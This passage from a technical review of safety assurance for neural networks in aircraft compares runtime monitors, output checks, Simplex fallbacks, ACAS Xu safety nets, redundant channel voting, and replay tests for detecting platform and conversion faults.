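This is eleven times as high. A monitor that runs on the same chip and uses the same library could easily fail for the same reason as the network, so the developer has to justify any claim that the two are independent.

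### What each safeguard catches

Most safeguards for neural networks are designed for unusual inputs. The table compares how they handle both these inputs and errors from the platform.

| Safeguard | Unusual image | Rounding changes one decision | Conversion fault affects every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Often caught | Not caught | Caught only if it visibly alters the monitored pixels |
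| Output check | Caught if the output is implausible | Rarely caught | Caught if the output is implausible or contradicts another sensor |
| Filtering over time | Smoothed out if brief | Usually smoothed out | Not caught |
| Conventional fallback | Limited if a monitor triggers it | Limited if a monitor triggers it | Limited if a monitor triggers it |

**Input monitors** check whether an image resembles the data for which the developer has evidence. Simple ones measure altitude, time of day, brightness or contrast. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring image quality in each part of the picture, because glare may hide an aircraft in one corner while the average looks normal. Rescaling a dark image to normal brightness doesn't restore lost detail, so the monitor should also check the original. More complex monitors use a second network to compress and reconstruct the image, then measure the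 reconstruction error. Such a monitor needs to be tested separately on the flight computer, because converting its network can shift this error relative to the alarm threshold.

An input monitor can detect a fault in image preparation, such as swapped colours, if it checks the pixels that enter the network. It doesn't examine the network's computation, so it can't detect a wrong kernel or a corrupted weight.

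**Output checks** test for impossible or inconsistent results, such as a box outside the image or an aircraft that jumps several kilometres between frames. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation, in which a receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals agree. The landing system checks its network's predictions in a similar way. It also uses the network's estimates of its uncertainty, which can be wrong in abnormal conditions.

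Confidences also need to be accurate, which means that about 30% of detections with a confidence of 70% are wrong. Quantization can make them less accurate, so the developer should check them again on the target model. An aircraft that a traffic detector misses is a harder problem, because there is no output to check. Another sensor can help, such as a receiver for the positions that many aircraft broadcast, but that receiver can't detect a glider that broadcasts nothing.

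EASA's guidance also mentions monitoring a network's internal features, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* calls a critical gap. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds that existing monitoring methods come from separate research communities and each cover only part of the risk.

**Filtering over time** combines a network's successive outputs. If the network misses an aircraft in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in six given frames in a row is one in a million. If haze causes the misses, they cluster, and the chance may be close to 10%. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to look for regions of the input space where errors persist.

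A rounding difference that moves one confidence score across a threshold usually affects few frames, so a tracker can bridge the gap. A conversion fault, however, can cause the same error in every frame. Suppose a box's position has a random error of 3 pixels, and wrong padding shifts it by another 2 pixels each time. Averaging 36 independent frames reduces the random error to 0.5 pixels but leaves the 2-pixel shift. The tracker may then report a wrong position with high confidence.

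**Conventional fallback** software can take over when a monitor detects danger. *GURU* (2026) traces this arrangement, known as Simplex, to work by Sha in 2001. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system in which a network finds the runway centreline. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, or if a conventional vision program's result differs greatly from the network's. This works whether haze or a faulty converter caused the network's error.

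But Cima and colleagues don't accept this arrangement as a general substitute for assuring the network. Stopping on a runway may be dangerous, and a monitor that recognises every aircraft the network misses would have to detect aircraft at least as well as the network does. Switching between the network and the fallback can also introduce new failures. They therefore want the network, tracker and input monitor to keep a high assurance level even with a fallback. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) also see the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. They let monitors use the network's outputs, which such designs normally prohibit, and derive conditions under which this remains safe.

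### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

A fallback is most convincing when the correct answer is already known. ACAS Xu has this advantage, because its tables define the right advisory for each listed situation. The tables are too large for most avionics. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, replace most of them with networks and keep the entries that the networks can't safely replace. Their method has five steps:

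1. Train networks on all the table entries. Memorising them is the aim, so there is no separate test set.
2. Divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries.
3. For each box, try to prove that the network gives only advisories that appear at the corners.
4. Store the table entries for every box where the proof fails. This collection is the "safety net".
5. In flight, look up the current situation. If it lies in a stored box, use the table entries, and otherwise use the network.

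The team checked 304,000 boxes, defined by the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft. A fast, incomplete verifier took about 15 minutes per network, and slower ones needed another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it left undecided. Damour and colleagues report a safety net of about 4 kilobytes for their two preferred networks, but Christensen, Stefani and colleagues quote 162 and 39 kilobytes from the same work in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). All of these figures are far smaller than the networks, which take up more than 100 megabytes.

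Several gaps remained. The team fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one of the vertical situations. The complete problem has about 36.8 billion boxes, some 120,000 times as many as the team considered. The team argued that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, but did not prove the result for all speeds. In about 13% of the boxes, the corners have different advisories, and the proof accepts any of them. If the advisory is a left turn at one corner and a right turn at another, the network may output either.

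The team also left the effects of the flight computer to future work. If rounding there changes an advisory in a box that only just passed, the lookup still sends the situation to the network. Agreement with the tables also doesn't prove that aircraft never collide. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had such a proof for the network-based controller. Damour and colleagues treated the standardised tables as the requirement, and planned simulations and further analysis of whole encounters.

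Measurements on other ACAS Xu networks show why a safety net is needed. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five of the 45 networks most often used in research. These matched the lookup tables in 92% to 99% of situations that call for no action, but in only 57% to 70% of those that call for a turn.

Christensen and colleagues built open-source safety nets for two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every table point and stored each point where a network gave a wrong answer.

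| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every table point, however poor the network is, because a worse network only requires a larger safety net. As in Jia and Rinard's method, the program first moves each situation to the nearest table point, so the guarantee doesn't cover any effect of this shift on the advice.

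The researchers say their exhaustive check satisfies EASA's objective IMP-11, which concerns tests on the target platform, but they describe running their networks only on a workstation. If the flight computer gives a different answer at one point, the safety net may lack the entry that would correct it. The developer can avoid this by repeating the check on the flight computer. At the workstation's speed, checking all 2.15 million points for turns takes about 43 seconds, so a computer a hundred times slower would need little more than an hour. A production system would have far more points to check.

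Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions with identical branches merged. One table of nearly 90 million situations becomes a diagram of 483,638 nodes that preserves every advisory. The diagram's answers don't depend on rounding, so it is an attractive alternative where a complete table exists. Camera images have no such table, so neither method can provide the same guarantee for the traffic detector.

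### Two channels and a tolerance

Aircraft often carry several computers, or channels, for the same function. If two identical channels run the same repeatable program, a voter can require their outputs to match to the last bit. This catches a flipped weight in one channel but not wrong padding, because both channels contain the same mistake. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared faults is software faults present in every identical copy, and the usual defence is to use different designs.

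Channels with different processors, converters and libraries are less likely to share a conversion fault, but they still share any flaw in the trained weights. Rounding also makes their outputs differ even when every channel works correctly, so the voter that compares them needs a tolerance.

Suppose two such channels calculate the direction to another aircraft. One uses 8-bit integers, and their results differ by up to 0.3 degrees even without a fault. The developer sets the tolerance to 0.3 degrees to avoid false alarms. A conversion fault then adds 0.2 degrees to one channel's result.

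| Difference without the fault | Difference with the fault | Voter |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3° | −0.1° | Accepts |
| 0° | 0.2° | Accepts |
| 0.2° | 0.4° | Raises an alarm |

In the first case, the fault even brings the channels closer together. The voter is guaranteed to detect a fault only if it exceeds 0.6 degrees, which is the tolerance plus the largest normal difference. At a distance of 3 kilometres, 0.6 degrees corresponds to about 31 metres.

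Averaging the differences over many frames can reveal smaller faults, but it takes longer. If the normal differences average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the average of 100 independent frames has a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees. A constant shift of 0.2 degrees is then easy to detect.

Voting on final decisions causes unnecessary disagreements when a confidence lies close to the threshold. It is better to compare the confidences and apply the threshold once to the combined value. With three channels, two correct ones can outvote a single faulty one, but if two channels use the same faulty converter, they outvote the correct one.

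Separately trained networks would provide more diversity, but Zhuang and colleagues' networks disagreed on about 15% of images even though they had the same design and data. So a voter can't treat every disagreement as a fault.

### Freezing the configuration and replaying inputs

All this evidence applies to one configuration, so the developer has to freeze and identify that configuration. The record should cover the weights, program, compiler, libraries, driver, microcode and chip revision, as well as the batch size, number of cores, clock settings and selected kernels. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021) that DO-178C's configuration management works for learned software at any assurance level. But they advise against treating weights as a parameter data item, which is what Valot and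 colleagues did, because DO-178C would then require verifying all the behaviour the weights produce. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network.

A replay test checks whether the installed system still behaves like the frozen one. The computer runs stored inputs and compares the results with known outputs. At 300 tiles per second, a start-up test of 1,000 tiles takes about three seconds. After maintenance, a technician can run 100,000 tiles in under six minutes.

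The test should compare raw scores, or a hash of them, because many changes alter the scores but not the final decisions. For example, replaying a single image would have exposed the kernel switch in Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's 32-bit test. But an exact comparison requires repeatable software, because a GPU that chooses kernels by timing them could fail the test without being faulty.

| Problem | Does a replay test find it? |
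|---|---|
| Wrong software version or different kernel | Usually, if the scores change |
| Corrupted weight | Only if it affects a stored input |
| Bit flip after the test | No |
| Conversion fault present from the beginning | Only if the known outputs come from a trusted reference |
| Dirty lens or misaligned camera | No, if the test bypasses the camera |
| Missed deadline in a hot computer | Only if the test measures time under those conditions |
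| Poor performance in unfamiliar weather | No |

Outputs recorded on the flight computer are best for detecting later changes, since later outputs should match them exactly. To find conversion faults, the developer also needs outputs from the trained model or a reference implementation, compared within a tolerance. A 1,000-tile test has a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one tile in 10,000. Adding inputs with extreme values and inputs where the decision is close makes detection more likely.

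### Updates and replacement processors

Developers can't keep a configuration frozen forever, because drivers need fixes and chips go out of production. How much they have to verify again after a change depends on what the change could affect.

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Driver, library, compiler or microcode | Output comparison, execution times, and any proof or safety net that depends on rounding |
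| New revision of the same chip | Review of known faults, output comparison and execution times |
| Different processor | All verification of the target model and hardware |
| Camera or image preparation | Evidence that the data are representative, and performance tests |
| Weights | Verification of the trained and target models |

A replay with identical outputs supports keeping the earlier performance results, but it covers only the stored inputs. The developer also needs to explain why the change can't affect the outputs for other inputs, for example with a review showing that the new driver doesn't change the network's kernels. If outputs change but stay within the error margin, the developer has to compare outputs on enough new inputs to support the original claim. Even a driver that leaves every output unchanged needs new timing tests if it schedules work differently.

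Replacing an obsolete processor across a fleet takes time, so two target models may be in service together. Each needs its own reference outputs, and operators should record which model produced each reported error. Otherwise, a problem with the new processor could go unnoticed in fleet-wide averages.

Small differences also add up in a large fleet. If the new processor changes the result for one tile in a million, each aircraft has about one changed result an hour. For 500 aircraft that each fly three hours a day, that is roughly 1,600 changed results a day. Most may be harmless, but the developer has to find out which kinds of object the changes involve.

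Replacing only one computer in a pair of identical channels also makes the channels round differently, so a voter that requires identical bits raises false alarms. Mechanics can replace both computers together, or the developer can add a tolerance to the voter and justify accepting the faults it might hide. An integer network with fixed rounding and overflow rules makes replacement easier, because the new processor can reproduce the old outputs exactly. The developer still has to verify the new processor's timing and its resistance to heat and radiation.
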